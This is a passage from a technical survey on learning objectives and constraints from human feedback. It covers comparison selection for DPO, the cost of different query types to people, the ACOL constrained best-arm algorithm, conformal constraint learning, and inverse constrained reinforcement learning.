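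Han and colleagues also trained language models. They used GPT-2-large to write film reviews and selected 175 comparisons for DPO. The selected comparisons gave a better trade-off between positive sentiment and distance from the reference policy than arbitrary ones did. For a 2.8-billion-parameter model, they selected 80,400 or 96,480 pairs from a pool of 160,800 dialogue comparisons. With GPT-4.1 as judge, the resulting model's answers were preferred more often than those of a model trained on arbitrary pairs, at every sampling temperature they tried. These experiments support selecting comparisons over using arbitrary ones, but only the simulation included a comparison with other designs, and the models are small by current standards.

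Their design fixes the questions in advance, which suits annotation in large batches. *Policy Learning via Active Preference Collection with Applications to AI Prompt Routing* (2026) instead adapts its questions as answers arrive, choosing which language models to compare to learn which one should answer each prompt. It reduces uncertainty during data collection and then uses standard optimization, whereas pessimistic methods account for uncertainty when they optimize the policy.

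Its sampling rule is designed for large samples and can waste questions in small ones. If two pairs should get the same number of comparisons but have 100 and 80 so far, the rule still divides new questions equally between them instead of first asking about the pair with 80. It also never stops asking about clearly worse models, although it asks about them less and less.

### What a question costs people

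All these results are stated in numbers of questions, but some types of question take people much longer to answer than others. Chen and colleagues measured this difference in a study of their system Active-MoSH. For each objective, users can set a soft bound, which they would like to reach, and a hard bound, which an option must not violate. After seeing a few options, the user moves one bound with a slider. The system then treats the options closest to the new bound as the most relevant and updates its estimates of both the weights and the bounds.

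To choose what to show next, Active-MoSH samples plausible weights and bounds and finds good options for them. It then reduces these options to a small set that contains a nearly best option for every plausible weight vector. A theorem guarantees that this set, if allowed to be slightly larger than k options, covers the plausible weights at least as well as any set of k options. The theorem does not bound the loss of the user's final choice. In simulations, replacing this selection with random sampling slowed learning considerably.

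In the user study, 21 people recruited online picked AI-generated magazine covers that balanced realism against vivid colours. The table gives the mean time per answer, with standard deviations, and the average rating of mental effort on a five-point scale.

| Type of answer | Seconds | Rated effort |
|---|---|---|
| Pick the better of two | 2.8 ± 1.4 | 2.75 |
| Move one bound | 9.7 ± 4.7 | 3.75 |
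| Rank all the options | 11.5 ± 12.3 | 2.25 |
| Rank some of the options | 16.7 ± 14.0 | 3.00 |

Moving a bound took about three and a half times as long as a pairwise comparison, and ranking some of the options took six times as long. A full ranking took four times as long, but participants rated it as easier than a pairwise comparison. The task was simple and the sample small, so the ratios may be quite different for long chatbot answers or medical plans.

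By the second round of feedback, participants had found better options with Active-MoSH than with pairwise comparisons or full rankings, but its advantage over partial rankings was not statistically significant. In a separate test on radiotherapy plans for three past cancer patients, an expert had 30 minutes to match plans that clinicians had approved. The expert's plans scored an average of 1.11 with Active-MoSH and 0.80 with pairwise comparisons, where 1 means equal to the approved plan. Doctors know many of the relevant dose limits, and adjusting a bound lets them state those limits directly instead of revealing them through a series of choices.

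Chen and colleagues then repeated two of their simulations, this time counting each type of answer roughly in proportion to its measured time. On the radiotherapy problem, Active-MoSH reached 97% of the best achievable utility, against 77% for pairwise comparisons. On a truss-design problem, both reached 97%, because pairwise comparisons were quick enough to make up for each one giving less information.

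## Learning a constraint from noisy measurements

Comparisons show how options differ in value, but a constraint depends on an absolute level. An algorithm can learn about that level by measuring options one at a time. Lindner and colleagues study the case of a known objective and an unknown linear constraint, which they call constrained linear best-arm identification ("arm" is the bandit literature's term for an option).

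The algorithm starts with a finite list of $K$ options and the objective vector $r$. In each query, it picks an option $v$ and receives $\phi\cdot v$ plus noise with mean zero. It must return the best permitted option $v^*$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. It may query forbidden options, and it doesn't have to classify every option. For example, once the cookie manufacturer knows that customers like one recipe, it doesn't need to find out whether they like recipes with more calories.

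The formulas below treat $\tau$ as known. If it is unknown, adding a constant feature to every option turns $\tau$ into one more unknown weight. Each measurement must then be of how far the option is from the limit, $\phi\cdot v-\tau$, because measurements of $\phi\cdot v$ alone contain no information about $\tau$.

### Distance to the boundary

An option is hard to classify when its value lies close to the limit. Lindner and colleagues derive a lower bound on the number of queries from the smallest change in $\phi$ that would change the right answer.

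Suppose that the noise is Gaussian with variance 1 and that the algorithm makes $N$ queries, spending a share $\lambda_v$ of them on option $v$. Let $\Sigma_\lambda=\sum_v\lambda_v\,vv^\top$. If the true parameter is $\phi$, the expected log-likelihood ratio between $\phi$ and an alternative $\phi+u$ is

$$\frac N2\,\|u\|^2_{\Sigma_\lambda}.$$

This ratio measures how well the data distinguish the two parameters. If the parameters have different best options, an algorithm that is right with probability at least $1-\delta$ under both needs a ratio of at least $\log\frac{1}{2.4\,\delta}$. A smaller $u$ therefore requires more queries.

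A change $u$ can alter the answer by making $v^*$ forbidden or by permitting an option with a higher reward. In both cases it has to move some option $v$ across the boundary, so $|u\cdot v|$ must be at least $|\phi\cdot v-\tau|$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the smallest change that achieves this has

$$\|u\|^2_{\Sigma_\lambda}=\frac{(\phi\cdot v-\tau)^2}{\|v\|^2_{\Sigma_\lambda^{-1}}}.$$

Inserting the option that is easiest to move gives the lower bound

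$$N\;\ge\;2\log\frac{1}{2.4\,\delta}\;\max_{v:\ r\cdot v\,\ge\, r\cdot v^*}\frac{\|v\|^2_{\Sigma_\lambda^{-1}}}{(\phi\cdot v-\tau)^2}.$$

The numerator is the uncertainty about an option under the chosen queries, and the denominator is the option's squared distance to the boundary. Options with reward below $v^*$ do not appear, because whether they are permitted does not change the answer.

Lindner and colleagues define the complexity $H$ of a problem as this maximum under the best possible allocation $\lambda$. Let $C$ be the distance from the boundary to the closest option. The theorem of Kiefer and Wolfowitz guarantees an allocation that brings every $\|v\|^2_{\Sigma_\lambda^{-1}}$ down to $d$ or less, so

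$$H\le\frac{d}{C^2}.$$

Halving $C$ quadruples this worst case. Some problems reach it, such as one with $d$ linearly independent options that all lie at distance $C$ from the boundary, where only the least rewarding option is permitted. Measuring one of these options gives no information about the others.

### The ACOL algorithm

The best allocation depends on $\phi$, which the algorithm doesn't know. Lindner and colleagues' method, Adaptive Constraint Learning (ACOL), approximates this allocation by focusing its queries on the options that could still be the answer. It works in rounds $t=1,2,\dots$, starting with every option undecided.

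1. Choose the allocation $\lambda$ that minimizes the largest uncertainty $\|v\|_{\Sigma_\lambda^{-1}}$ among the undecided options. The queries themselves may go to any option.
2. Calculate how many queries will make the confidence interval of every undecided option at most $2^{-t}$ wide, and make them.
3. Estimate $\phi$ by least squares from this round's measurements alone, and compute an interval for each option's constraint value.
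4. Mark an option as permitted if its whole interval lies within the limit, and as forbidden if its whole interval lies beyond it.
5. Drop every undecided option that has no more reward than the best option marked as permitted.
6. If no undecided option remains, return the best permitted one. Otherwise start the next round.

An interval narrower than $C$ cannot contain both an option's true value and the limit. The intervals halve in width each round, so the algorithm needs at most about $R=\lceil\log_2(1/C)\rceil$ rounds. Round $t$ is allowed to fail with probability $\delta^2/t^2$, which keeps the total failure probability below $\delta$.

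Lindner and colleagues prove that, up to a constant factor, the number of queries is at most

$$\log\frac{K R^2}{\delta^2}\;\sum_{t=1}^{R}\ \min_\lambda\max_{v\in U_t}\frac{\|v\|^2_{\Sigma_\lambda^{-1}}}{(\phi\cdot v-\tau)^2},$$

where $U_t$ is the set of options still undecided at the start of round $t$. Each term of the sum is at most $d/C^2$, so in the worst case ACOL matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors. On easier problems, the remaining gap depends on how closely $U_t$ approximates the options that are at least as rewarding as $v^*$.

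The number of queries still grows without bound as $C$ approaches zero. A designer who can accept a small violation $\alpha$ can avoid this by stopping once every interval is at most $\alpha$ wide and accepting each option whose interval has its lower end at or below the limit. The accepted set then includes every permitted option, and nothing in it exceeds the limit by more than $\alpha$. The best accepted option is therefore at least as rewarding as $v^*$, and the worst-case number of queries is about $d/\alpha^2$, however small $C$ is.

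### An instance with irrelevant dimensions

One of the paper's test problems has $d+1$ options in $d$ dimensions. The first $d-1$ are unit vectors along the first $d-1$ axes, and the other two lie on the last axis, at 0.95 and 1.05. Both $r$ and $\phi$ equal the unit vector along the last axis, and the threshold is 1. The first $d-1$ options are therefore permitted but have zero reward, the option at 0.95 is the best permitted one, and the option at 1.05 is forbidden.

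The last two options both lie 0.05 from the boundary, so with $d=10$ the worst-case complexity is $10/0.05^2=4{,}000$. The instance's own complexity is much lower. Only the last two options are at least as rewarding as the optimum, and measuring either one reveals the single weight that matters. If all queries go to the option at 1.05, its squared uncertainty is 1 and that of the option at 0.95 is 0.82. This gives

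$$H=\frac{1}{0.05^2}=400,$$

whatever the value of $d$. If the threshold were unknown too, $H$ would be 800, because the algorithm would have to measure both options.

The table applies ACOL's round-length formula to this instance, with noise variance 1 and $\delta=0.05$. The last column gives the number of queries that would make the intervals of all 11 options equally narrow.

| Round | Undecided options at the start | Interval width afterwards | ACOL's queries | Queries if all options count |
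|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 1/2 | 2,685 | 2,685 |
| 2 | 2 | 1/4 | 1,251 | 12,513 |
| 3 | 1 or 2, usually 2 | 1/8 | 5,420 | 54,203 |
| 4 | 1 or 2 | 1/16 | 22,860 | 228,598 |

The first round settles the nine irrelevant options, which lie at distance 1 from the boundary. The algorithm nearly always finishes after the fourth round, using about 32,000 queries, compared with 298,000 for treating all options alike. The lower bound for this instance is about 1,700 queries, so a guarantee "up to constants and logarithms" still allows the algorithm to use about 19 times that many.

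### The cost of adapting every query

ACOL discards its measurements at the end of each round because confidence intervals are narrower when the choice of queries doesn't depend on the answers. In the example, it discards 29% of all its data before the last round.

Let $D$ be the sum of $vv^\top$ over all queries. If the queries are fixed in advance, the error in the estimate of one option's value is a sum of independent noise terms with fixed weights. With probability at least $1-\delta$, it is at most

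$$\|v\|_{D^{-1}}\sqrt{2\log(2/\delta)} .$$

If each query depends on earlier answers, the weights also depend on the noise, and this argument fails. The standard remedy is to bound the error in all $d$ directions at once. The squared length of that error is of order $d$, so the intervals are wider by a factor of about $\sqrt d$. Since width is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of queries, reaching the same width takes about $d$ times as many queries.

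Lattimore proves in *A Lower Bound for Linear and Kernel Regression with Adaptive Covariates* that this wider interval cannot be improved in general. In the proof, an adversary chooses the queries and a statistician tries to estimate the first of $d+1$ weights. With probability ½ all the weights are zero, and otherwise the first is 1 and the rest are random. At every moment the adversary sets the first feature so that the second hypothesis, given the current estimate of the other weights, also predicts a reading of exactly zero. The readings therefore never favor either hypothesis, and the probability of each stays at ½. With ten other weights and 1,000 units of measurement, the expected squared error relative to the variance that the standard formula gives for fixed queries is about 9.3 instead of about 1. The proof uses continuous time, but Lattimore's experiments suggest that the result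 also holds for separate queries.

*Statistical Limits of Adaptive Linear Models* (2023) likewise notes that with arbitrarily adaptive data, even a single weight cannot be estimated at a rate independent of the dimension, and studies estimators whose error depends on how adaptive the data are. An algorithm designed to learn need not choose queries that make estimation this hard. For finding the best option without a constraint, *Fully adaptive algorithm for pure exploration in linear bandits* (2017) traces the extra $\sqrt d$ to a loose step in the analysis and bounds the total number of samples without that factor.

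Lindner and colleagues also test a greedy version, G-ACOL, which keeps all its data and always queries the undecided option with the greatest uncertainty. It can stop after any query, but its guarantee is weaker because it needs the wider intervals.

### Tests against an oracle and in a driving simulator

In synthetic tests, Lindner and colleagues compared ACOL with an oracle that knows $\phi$ and uses the best allocation, and with baselines that spread queries uniformly or reduced uncertainty about all options equally. All the methods found the right option. ACOL needed fewer queries than the baselines and came close to the oracle. Adding irrelevant dimensions increased the number of queries the baselines needed but not the number ACOL needed. ACOL also did better than the baselines on problems with random options on a sphere, in up to at least 30 dimensions.

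With the intervals derived from theory, G-ACOL needed more queries than ACOL. Lindner and colleagues replaced them with much narrower intervals, whose width they had tuned on one of the test problems. This cut the number of queries by orders of magnitude, and the algorithm still found the right option every time. That success is unsurprising, because the measurement noise had a standard deviation of only 0.05 and, by the paper's formulas, even the narrower intervals extended about ten standard errors to each side. With yes-or-no answers, whose standard deviation can be as high as 1, intervals with the same setting might extend only half a standard error to each side.

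The driving test uses such answers. A car on a simulated three-lane highway follows one of a set of precomputed controllers, each a sequence of 20 steering and acceleration commands. The known objective rewards driving at a target speed. The hidden constraint adds up weighted offences, such as getting too close to another car (0.8), driving backwards (0.5) and leaving the street (0.3), and caps the total at 1. A simulated judge answers $+1$ or $-1$. After constraint values are rescaled to lie between $-1$ and 1, the probability of $+1$ is $(1+\phi\cdot v)/2$, so the expected answer is $\phi\cdot v$ and the same analysis applies. Labels that follow other models, or that arrive at random, need the methods of the next section.

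ACOL needed about 100,000 answers with its guarantee. Tuning the intervals reduced this to about 1,000 but removed the guarantee. At ten seconds per answer, a person would need about 280 hours to give 100,000 answers and less than three hours to give 1,000. Above a certain interval width, the tuned algorithms always returned the right controller, but the researchers could check this only because they knew the true constraint, which a designer still learning it would not.

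### Constraints and penalties when the task changes

Instead of imposing a constraint, a designer can add a penalty to the objective and maximize $r\cdot v-\kappa\,\phi\cdot v$ for some strength $\kappa$. However, a strength that works in one environment may not work in another, as the earlier car controllers A (9, 2), B (6, 6) and C (2, 9) show. If comfort must be at least 5, B is the fastest permitted controller. Maximizing speed plus $\kappa$ times comfort also selects B if $\kappa$ is between 0.75 and 1.33. If a new road doubles every controller's speed, that range becomes 1.5 to 2.67. A designer who keeps $\kappa=1$ then gets A, which violates the comfort limit, whereas applying the limit directly still selects B.

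Sometimes no penalty works. If B scored (5, 5), it would still be the fastest permitted controller, but a $\kappa$ below 1 would select A and a $\kappa$ above 1 would select C.

Lindner and colleagues found both problems in the simulator. When the goal changed from keeping a speed to pulling over on the right, the old penalty was so strong that the car never completed the task. In all three scenarios (the original, this one and one with a blocked road), even with the smallest penalty that produced a permitted controller, the car earned less reward than with the constraint. The true limit was the same in all three by design, so the test shows the advantage of constraints when people's limits stay fixed.

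*Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar result for constraints inferred from an expert's behaviour. In its example, a path through an unsafe state earns 2 and a safe path earns 1, yet the expert takes the safe one. A learner can explain this choice with a penalty of 1.1 on the unsafe state, which reduces the unsafe path's value to 0.9. If a new environment changes the rewards to 2.1 for the unsafe path and 0.9 for the safe one, the penalized unsafe path is worth 1.0 and the learner takes it, whereas a learner that had inferred a rule forbidding the state would still take the safe path.

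The guarantee covers only situations that are forbidden in both environments, and only hard constraints, which allow no violation. If the limit allows some total cost, a change in the environment can offset a learned cost as well, although a change in rewards alone affects a learned cost less than it affects a penalty. The explicit constraint also takes more data to learn. Yue and colleagues' upper bound on the number of samples is larger than the bound for penalties by a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, ignoring other constants, where $\gamma$ is the discount applied to each future step. For $\gamma=0.9$ this factor is 100.

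They also tested both approaches in four grid worlds, raising the reward at the goal from 1 to between 2 and 15 and doubling the chance of a random move from 5% to 10%. The learned penalties led to unsafe policies in the new environments, though such large increases in reward are a severe test for a fixed penalty. The learned constraints reduced violations to zero and raised rewards to the expert's level.

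Constraints learned from behaviour can also fail to transfer. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) argues that such constraints depend on the dynamics of the system that produced the data. For example, an expert driver avoids collisions and any situation in which a collision is inevitable, but better brakes would make some of those situations safe.

### Staying within the limit while learning

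Unlike ACOL, some bandit algorithms must satisfy the constraint at every step. According to Lindner and colleagues, the methods of Amani and colleagues (2019) and Moradipari and colleagues (2021) choose only from a set of options that are almost certainly permitted, and expand this set as they learn. Both methods aim for a high total reward during learning and assume that the full set of options is convex and compact, so that small steps can lead from known safe options to better ones. Like ACOL, the method of Wang and colleagues (2022) looks for the best final option under a safety constraint, but it assumes that each dimension can be queried separately.

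Measuring only options known to be safe can make measurements much less informative. Lindner and colleagues tested this with ten options spaced evenly from 0 to 1. Each option's position is both its reward and its constraint value, and the limit is 0.25, so the best permitted option is at 0.22. A reading equals the unknown weight times the position, plus noise, so one reading at position 1 gives as much information about the weight as 20 readings at 0.22, and a reading at 0 gives none. G-ACOL, which can query any option, needed far fewer queries than a method that selects the most rewarding option already known to be safe.

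In the paper's other test problems, the safe method failed to reach the best option. No chain of safe intermediate steps connected the options, so reaching the best one would have risked a violation.

A third method selected the undecided option with the highest reward, whether or not it was safe. It was also less efficient than G-ACOL in this test, though with tuned intervals it did better on the random options on a sphere. High reward is only sometimes a good guide to which option to measure.

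### Unknown rewards and several constraints

ACOL handles one linear constraint. In the driving test, this constraint limits only the total of the offences, so a controller can make up for getting too close to another car by driving well in other respects. Separate limits would prevent this. Lindner and colleagues expected their ideas to extend to several constraints, and later work handles several without assuming that the reward is known.

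In *Asymptotically Optimal Linear Best Feasible Arm Identification with Fixed Budget*, Bian and Tan (2025) keep a single linear constraint, but each query returns a noisy reward as well as a noisy cost. They fix the number of queries in advance and minimize the probability of a wrong answer, which falls exponentially with the number of queries. Their algorithm achieves the best possible exponent. If the reward is known and the noise has variance 1, the exponent reduces to $1/(2H)$, with the same $H$ as before. For the instance with $H=400$, the probability of error after 4,000 queries would be roughly $e^{-5}$, or 0.7%, if the asymptotic formula already holds at that size.

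In drug development, potency, toxicity and solubility each need their own experiment. *Constrained Best Arm Identification with Tests for Feasibility* (Cai and Kandasamy, 2025) therefore lets the algorithm choose both an option and which property to test. The number of tests needed again depends on the inverse squared distance to the limit. Rejecting an option is easier than accepting it because one violated constraint is enough to rule it out, so the number of tests depends only on the clearest violation. Accepting an option requires checking every constraint, so the tests for each constraint add up.

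For example, suppose both limits are 0.5. Rejecting a drug with values of 0.9 and 0.55 takes $1/0.4^2\approx6$ measurements, while accepting a drug with values of 0.4 and 0.3 takes $1/0.1^2+1/0.2^2=125$, with both counts multiplied by the same logarithmic factor in $\delta$.

An algorithm can also discard a drug because it is less potent than one already known to be acceptable. Checking safety first wastes tests on weak drugs that are close to a safety limit, while checking potency first wastes them on ranking strong drugs that are clearly toxic. Cai and Kandasamy's algorithm adapts to whether a drug is easier to rule out for safety or for potency. As $\delta$ approaches zero, its expected number of tests matches their lower bound. Unlike in ACOL, the drugs share no parameter, so testing one gives no information about another.

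When the limit applies to an average, the best choice may be a mixture of options. *Pure Exploration in Bandits with Linear Constraints* (2023) studies this problem with known constraints and unknown rewards, and gives the example of a person combining dishes to meet nutritional requirements. *Learning to Explore with Lagrangians for Bandits under Unknown Constraints* (Das and Basu, 2024) extends it to several unknown linear constraints. Each query returns a noisy reward and a noisy measurement for each constraint, and the algorithm looks for a permitted mixture whose reward is within a chosen tolerance of the best.

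The optimal mixture can be very sensitive to errors in the constraints. In an example with three options, Das and Basu change a constraint by 0.005, which shifts the optimal mixture and raises the number of samples needed to on the order of 40,000. Their algorithms keep every mixture that at least one plausible set of constraints would permit, to avoid excluding the true optimum. ACOL applies a stricter test to its final choice, returning only an option whose whole interval lies within the limit.

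Das and Basu prove that, as $\delta$ approaches zero, their first algorithm, LATS, needs at most about $1+s$ times as many samples as the bound for known constraints. Here $s$ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest slack, where slack is the amount by which the optimal mixture stays within a constraint. The optimal mixture usually meets at least one constraint exactly, which makes the smallest slack zero and $s$ infinite, so the result is informative only if no constraint binds.

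The stated bound for their second algorithm, LAGEX, is the same as for known constraints. This is hard to reconcile with the lower bound of Lindner and colleagues, under which an unknown constraint can require many measurements even when the rewards are known exactly. One possible explanation is that the recommended mixture comes from the generous set, which also contains mixtures slightly over the limit. In experiments, LAGEX needed the fewest samples of the algorithms that had to learn the constraints. It needed only slightly more samples than an algorithm that knew the constraints on a hard problem, but noticeably more on an easy one.

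## Learning a feasible set from yes-or-no labels and from demonstrations

ACOL's guarantee depends on measurements whose average gives an option's distance from the limit. Often the only data are "acceptable" or "not acceptable" labels on sampled options, and sometimes there are only examples of what people have done.

### Labels as a classification problem

Suppose options are drawn at random from some distribution and a person labels each one acceptable or unacceptable. If the true limit is $\phi\cdot v\le\tau$, the acceptable options form a halfspace, so learning the limit means finding a halfspace that separates the acceptable options from the unacceptable ones.

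The number of labels this takes depends on the VC dimension, the largest number of points that a family of classifiers can label in every possible way. For halfspaces with $d$ features it is $d+1$. If every label is correct, any halfspace that agrees with all of them misclassifies at most a share $\varepsilon$ of new options, with probability at least $1-\delta$, once the number of labels reaches a constant times

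$$\frac{d\log(1/\varepsilon)+\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}.$$

If some labels are wrong, or if no halfspace fits the true limit, the usual method is to pick the halfspace that disagrees with the fewest labels. The standard bound, which Chamon and Ribeiro extend to learning under constraints, is then of order

$$\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is now the amount by which the error exceeds that of the best halfspace. With 10 features, $\varepsilon=1\%$ and $\delta=5\%$, the formulas give about 4,900 and 130,000 labels, before constants. The slower rate is a worst case. If people mislabel every option with the same probability below one half, the number of labels again grows roughly as $1/\varepsilon$, with a larger constant.

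Both bounds limit the share of misclassified options under the sampling distribution. This is the right quantity for a filter that screens options drawn from that distribution. But an optimizer picks a single option for its high reward, and that option may be misclassified.

### Why the optimizer finds the errors

A classifier that labels 99% of options correctly can still lead the optimizer to choose a forbidden option most of the time. Suppose that 1,000 options are ranked by reward, the top 300 are forbidden, and the classifier wrongly approves each forbidden option with probability 1%, independently. The chance that it approves at least one of them is $1-0.99^{300}$, or about 95%. Whenever it does, the optimizer picks a forbidden option, because every forbidden option has a higher reward than every permitted one.

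The errors of a learned halfspace are not independent, but they can be just as harmful. Take options with 101 features, each uniform between 0 and 1. The goal is to maximize the first feature $x$, and the true limit is $x\le0.7$. Suppose the learned limit also depends slightly on the other features $y_1,\dots,y_{100}$:

$$x\;\le\;0.7+0.00434\sum_{j=1}^{100}(y_j-0.5).$$

For a typical option, high and low values of $y_j$ mostly cancel, so the learned limit is off by about 0.01 on average and the halfspace misclassifies about 1% of options. But the optimizer can set every $y_j$ to 1, which raises the learned limit to 0.92, and the chosen option then exceeds the true limit by 0.22. With $x$ as the only feature, a 1% classification error would allow a violation of only 0.01.

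Ovalle, Biegler and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Mixed-Integer Constraint Learning with Feasibility Guarantees*, describe the same problem in engineering design, where optimizers search for extreme points and so exploit small errors in a learned constraint. One of their tests was to find the cheapest food basket that met nutritional requirements and that a neural network classified as palatable. In cross-validation, an ordinary network classified 84.3% of baskets correctly, and the network for their method classified 83.3% correctly. Yet only their method, which adds a safety margin, produced baskets that were truly palatable in at least 90% of the test problems.

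Chamon and Ribeiro's definition of successful constrained learning also allows such failures. When a constraint is supposed to hold at every point, their definition requires it to hold only on a set with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$. The remaining points may be rare in the data, but an optimizer can still choose one of them.

### A threshold in one dimension

The simplest remedy is to choose only options that the labels prove to be permitted. Suppose the task is to maximize $x$, the true limit is 0.7, and people correctly label $n$ uniform random points between 0 and 1. The largest approved point is always permitted. It falls short of the limit by more than $t$ only if no sample landed in the last stretch of length $t$ below 0.7, which has probability

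$$(1-t)^n .$$

For $n=100$ and $t=0.03$ this is 4.8%, so the choice is within 0.03 of the limit with about 95% probability.

The midpoint between the largest approved point and the smallest rejected one is a more accurate estimate of the limit. But the limit is equally likely to lie in either half of that gap, so the midpoint exceeds it about half the time. More labels reduce the size of the violations but not their frequency.

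In general, the true limit is distributed almost uniformly across the gap. A point that lies a fraction $c$ of the way from the approved end to the rejected end therefore violates the limit with probability about $c$.

| Choice, with 100 labels | Probability of a violation | Average distance from the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Largest approved point | 0 | 0.010 |
| 5% of the way across the gap | 5% | 0.009 |
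| Midpoint | 50% | 0.005 |

The midpoint is the best of the three as an estimate and the worst as a choice if violations matter.

The rule of taking the largest approved point depends heavily on correct labels. If each label is wrong with probability 5%, the chance that at least one of the 100 points is both forbidden and approved is $1-0.985^{100}$, or 78%. With 1,000 labels, that chance is nearly 100%, and the largest approved point is typically around 0.98. Extra data make the rule worse because they add forbidden points that were approved by mistake, and the rule takes the largest approved point. With noisy labels, a designer has to repeat questions, or fit a threshold to all the labels and then subtract a margin for the threshold's uncertainty.

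### Inner approximations of convex sets

An inner approximation is a set that lies entirely within the true feasible set. The approved samples are one example, in any number of dimensions, as long as their labels are correct. Let $p(t)$ be the probability that a sampled option is permitted and within $t$ of the best permitted reward. The best approved sample then has suboptimality at most $t$ with probability at least $1-\delta$ if

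$$n\;\ge\;\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{p(t)} .$$

In the one-dimensional example, $p(t)=t$. With more features, $p(t)$ can be very small. Suppose there are five features, each limited to 0.7, and the goal is to maximize their sum. A sample within 0.15 of the best sum (an average of 0.03 per feature) has to fall in a corner of volume $0.15^5/120$. By this formula, getting such a sample with 95% confidence takes about 4.7 million labels.

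If the feasible set is convex, it contains every weighted average of the approved samples, so their convex hull is an inner approximation of the set. The hull doesn't help with the five-feature problem, because a linear objective always reaches its maximum over the hull at one of the samples. It is useful when the final choice must also satisfy other known constraints, or when the objective is curved and peaks between the samples.

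Additional knowledge about the shape of the limit helps far more. If the designer knows that each feature has a separate upper limit, they can take the largest approved value of each feature, even from different samples, and combine these values into a permitted option. About 640 labels then bring every feature to within 0.03 of its limit with 95% probability.

When the feasible set is a single halfspace, rejected options also help to prove that other options are permitted. If an approved option lies on the line segment between a new option and a rejected one, the new option must be permitted. If it were forbidden, everything on the segment would be forbidden too, including the approved option.

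An inner approximation or an overly strict fitted constraint can exclude the true optimum. *Decision-Aware Predictions for Right-Hand Side Parameters in Linear Programs* (2026) studies predictions of the constraint limits in a linear program. Standard predictors, trained without regard to the resulting decisions, seldom kept the true optimum within the predicted feasible set. Training that required the predicted set to contain past solutions did much better, and improved with more data. However, the models that most often kept the true optimum feasible also had the worst suboptimality.

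### Conformal constraint learning

Many constraints have no simple shape that would allow a proof of feasibility. *Mixed-Integer Optimization with Constraint Learning* (2025) trains a predictor, such as a neural network or decision tree, and writes it into the optimization problem as a constraint. Ovalle and colleagues add a margin for the predictor's errors in Conformal Mixed-Integer Constraint Learning (C-MICL). They set this margin with conformal prediction, which uses held-out data to turn any predictor's output into a set of plausible outcomes.

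For a numerical outcome, such as the output of a chemical reactor, the calibration works as follows:

1. Train a predictor $\hat h$ on part of the data, and a second model $\hat u$ that predicts the size of its errors.
2. For each of $N$ held-out examples $(v_i,y_i)$, compute the score $|\hat h(v_i)-y_i|/\hat u(v_i)$.
3. Let $\hat q$ be the score at rank $(1-\alpha)(N+1)$, rounded up. With 200 held-out examples and $\alpha=10\%$, this is the 181st smallest.
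4. Permit an option $v$ only if the whole interval $\hat h(v)\pm\hat q\,\hat u(v)$ lies within the allowed range.

With yes-or-no labels, the score measures how strongly the classifier indicates "not acceptable". Suppose the held-out data contain 100 forbidden options and $\alpha=10\%$. The cut-off is then set so that only the nine lowest-scoring of those 100 fall below it, and C-MICL permits a new option only if its score is also below the cut-off.

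If a new option comes from the same distribution as the held-out data, conformal prediction gives an interval or set that contains the option's true outcome with probability at least $1-\alpha$. Using separate cut-offs for permitted and forbidden options makes this guarantee hold within each group, so a sampled forbidden option passes with probability at most $\alpha$.

A 10% limit on the share of forbidden options that pass does little by itself to ensure that the chosen option is permitted. If 900 of 1,000 sampled options are forbidden, up to 90 of them may pass. If all 90 do, and half of the 100 permitted options also pass, about 64% of the passing options are forbidden, even before the optimizer picks among them. Such proportions are realistic, since at most about a fifth of the sampled designs in the reactor test met the requirement.

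The main theorem of Ovalle and colleagues goes further, stating that any solution of the C-MICL problem is truly feasible with probability at least $1-\alpha$. It additionally assumes conditional independence, meaning that among truly permitted options, and separately among truly forbidden ones, whether an option passes is unrelated to whether its conformal set contains the true outcome.

Taken literally, this independence assumption is stronger than the conclusion. An option passes only if its conformal set contains only acceptable outcomes, so if a forbidden option passes, its set cannot contain its true outcome. Under independence, the set would have to contain the true outcome at least $1-\alpha$ of the time, as it does for forbidden options in general. The assumption can therefore hold exactly only if no forbidden option ever passes, in which case every solution is feasible.

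Ovalle and colleagues treat the assumption as an approximation. They argue it is reasonable when the calibration data cover the region the optimizer searches, and acknowledge it may fail where the data are sparse. To support it, they report how often the conformal sets contained the true outcome for new random samples. For the reactor at $\alpha=10\%$, the sets did so for 95.4% of permitted designs and 89.3% of forbidden ones. These figures check the guarantee for random options, but the assumption is about the options that pass.

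The method's performance after optimization is better evidence. In the reactor test, the researchers minimized cost subject to a required output, using 1,000 simulated designs and 100 sets of costs. With all four kinds of predictor, C-MICL's solutions met the true requirement at least 90% of the time. No single predictor without a margin reached that level. Ensembles of up to 50 predictors came close only when they consisted of neural networks, and took about 100 times as long to solve. But C-MICL's objective values were about 7% worse than those of the ensembles. These results support using the margin in practice, but they don't establish a $1-\alpha$ guarantee for other problems.

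When people can still answer questions after the optimization, they can label the chosen option. If they reject it, the designer adds that label to the data and optimizes again. Each rejection corrects an error that affected the optimizer's choice and that random sampling might have missed.

### What demonstrations reveal

Demonstrations show only permitted behaviour. Without further assumptions, they are compatible both with a constraint that forbids everything else and with no constraint at all. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning (ICRL) narrows the possibilities by assuming that the demonstrator, usually called the expert, earns as much reward as the constraint allows, so any behaviour that would have earned more must be forbidden.

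A learner must know the reward to infer a limit from an expert's choice. Suppose an expert chooses B from the car controllers A (9, 2), B (6, 6) and C (2, 9), scored for speed and comfort. If the expert cares only about speed, A must break some limit, because it is faster than B. If the expert weighs speed and comfort equally, B is the best of the three, so the choice gives no evidence of a limit. In *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (ICRL), Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024) explain that many combinations of reward and constraint can account for the same demonstrations, which is why ICRL methods usually assume that the reward is known.

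Even unlimited demonstrations do not resolve this ambiguity. In *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023) study the reverse problem, in which the constraints are known and the reward is not. They prove that when the objective includes a strictly convex regularizer, such as an entropy term, and some policy strictly satisfies the constraints, the best constrained policy is also the best unconstrained policy for a different reward, which is the original reward minus a fixed penalty on the constrained costs.

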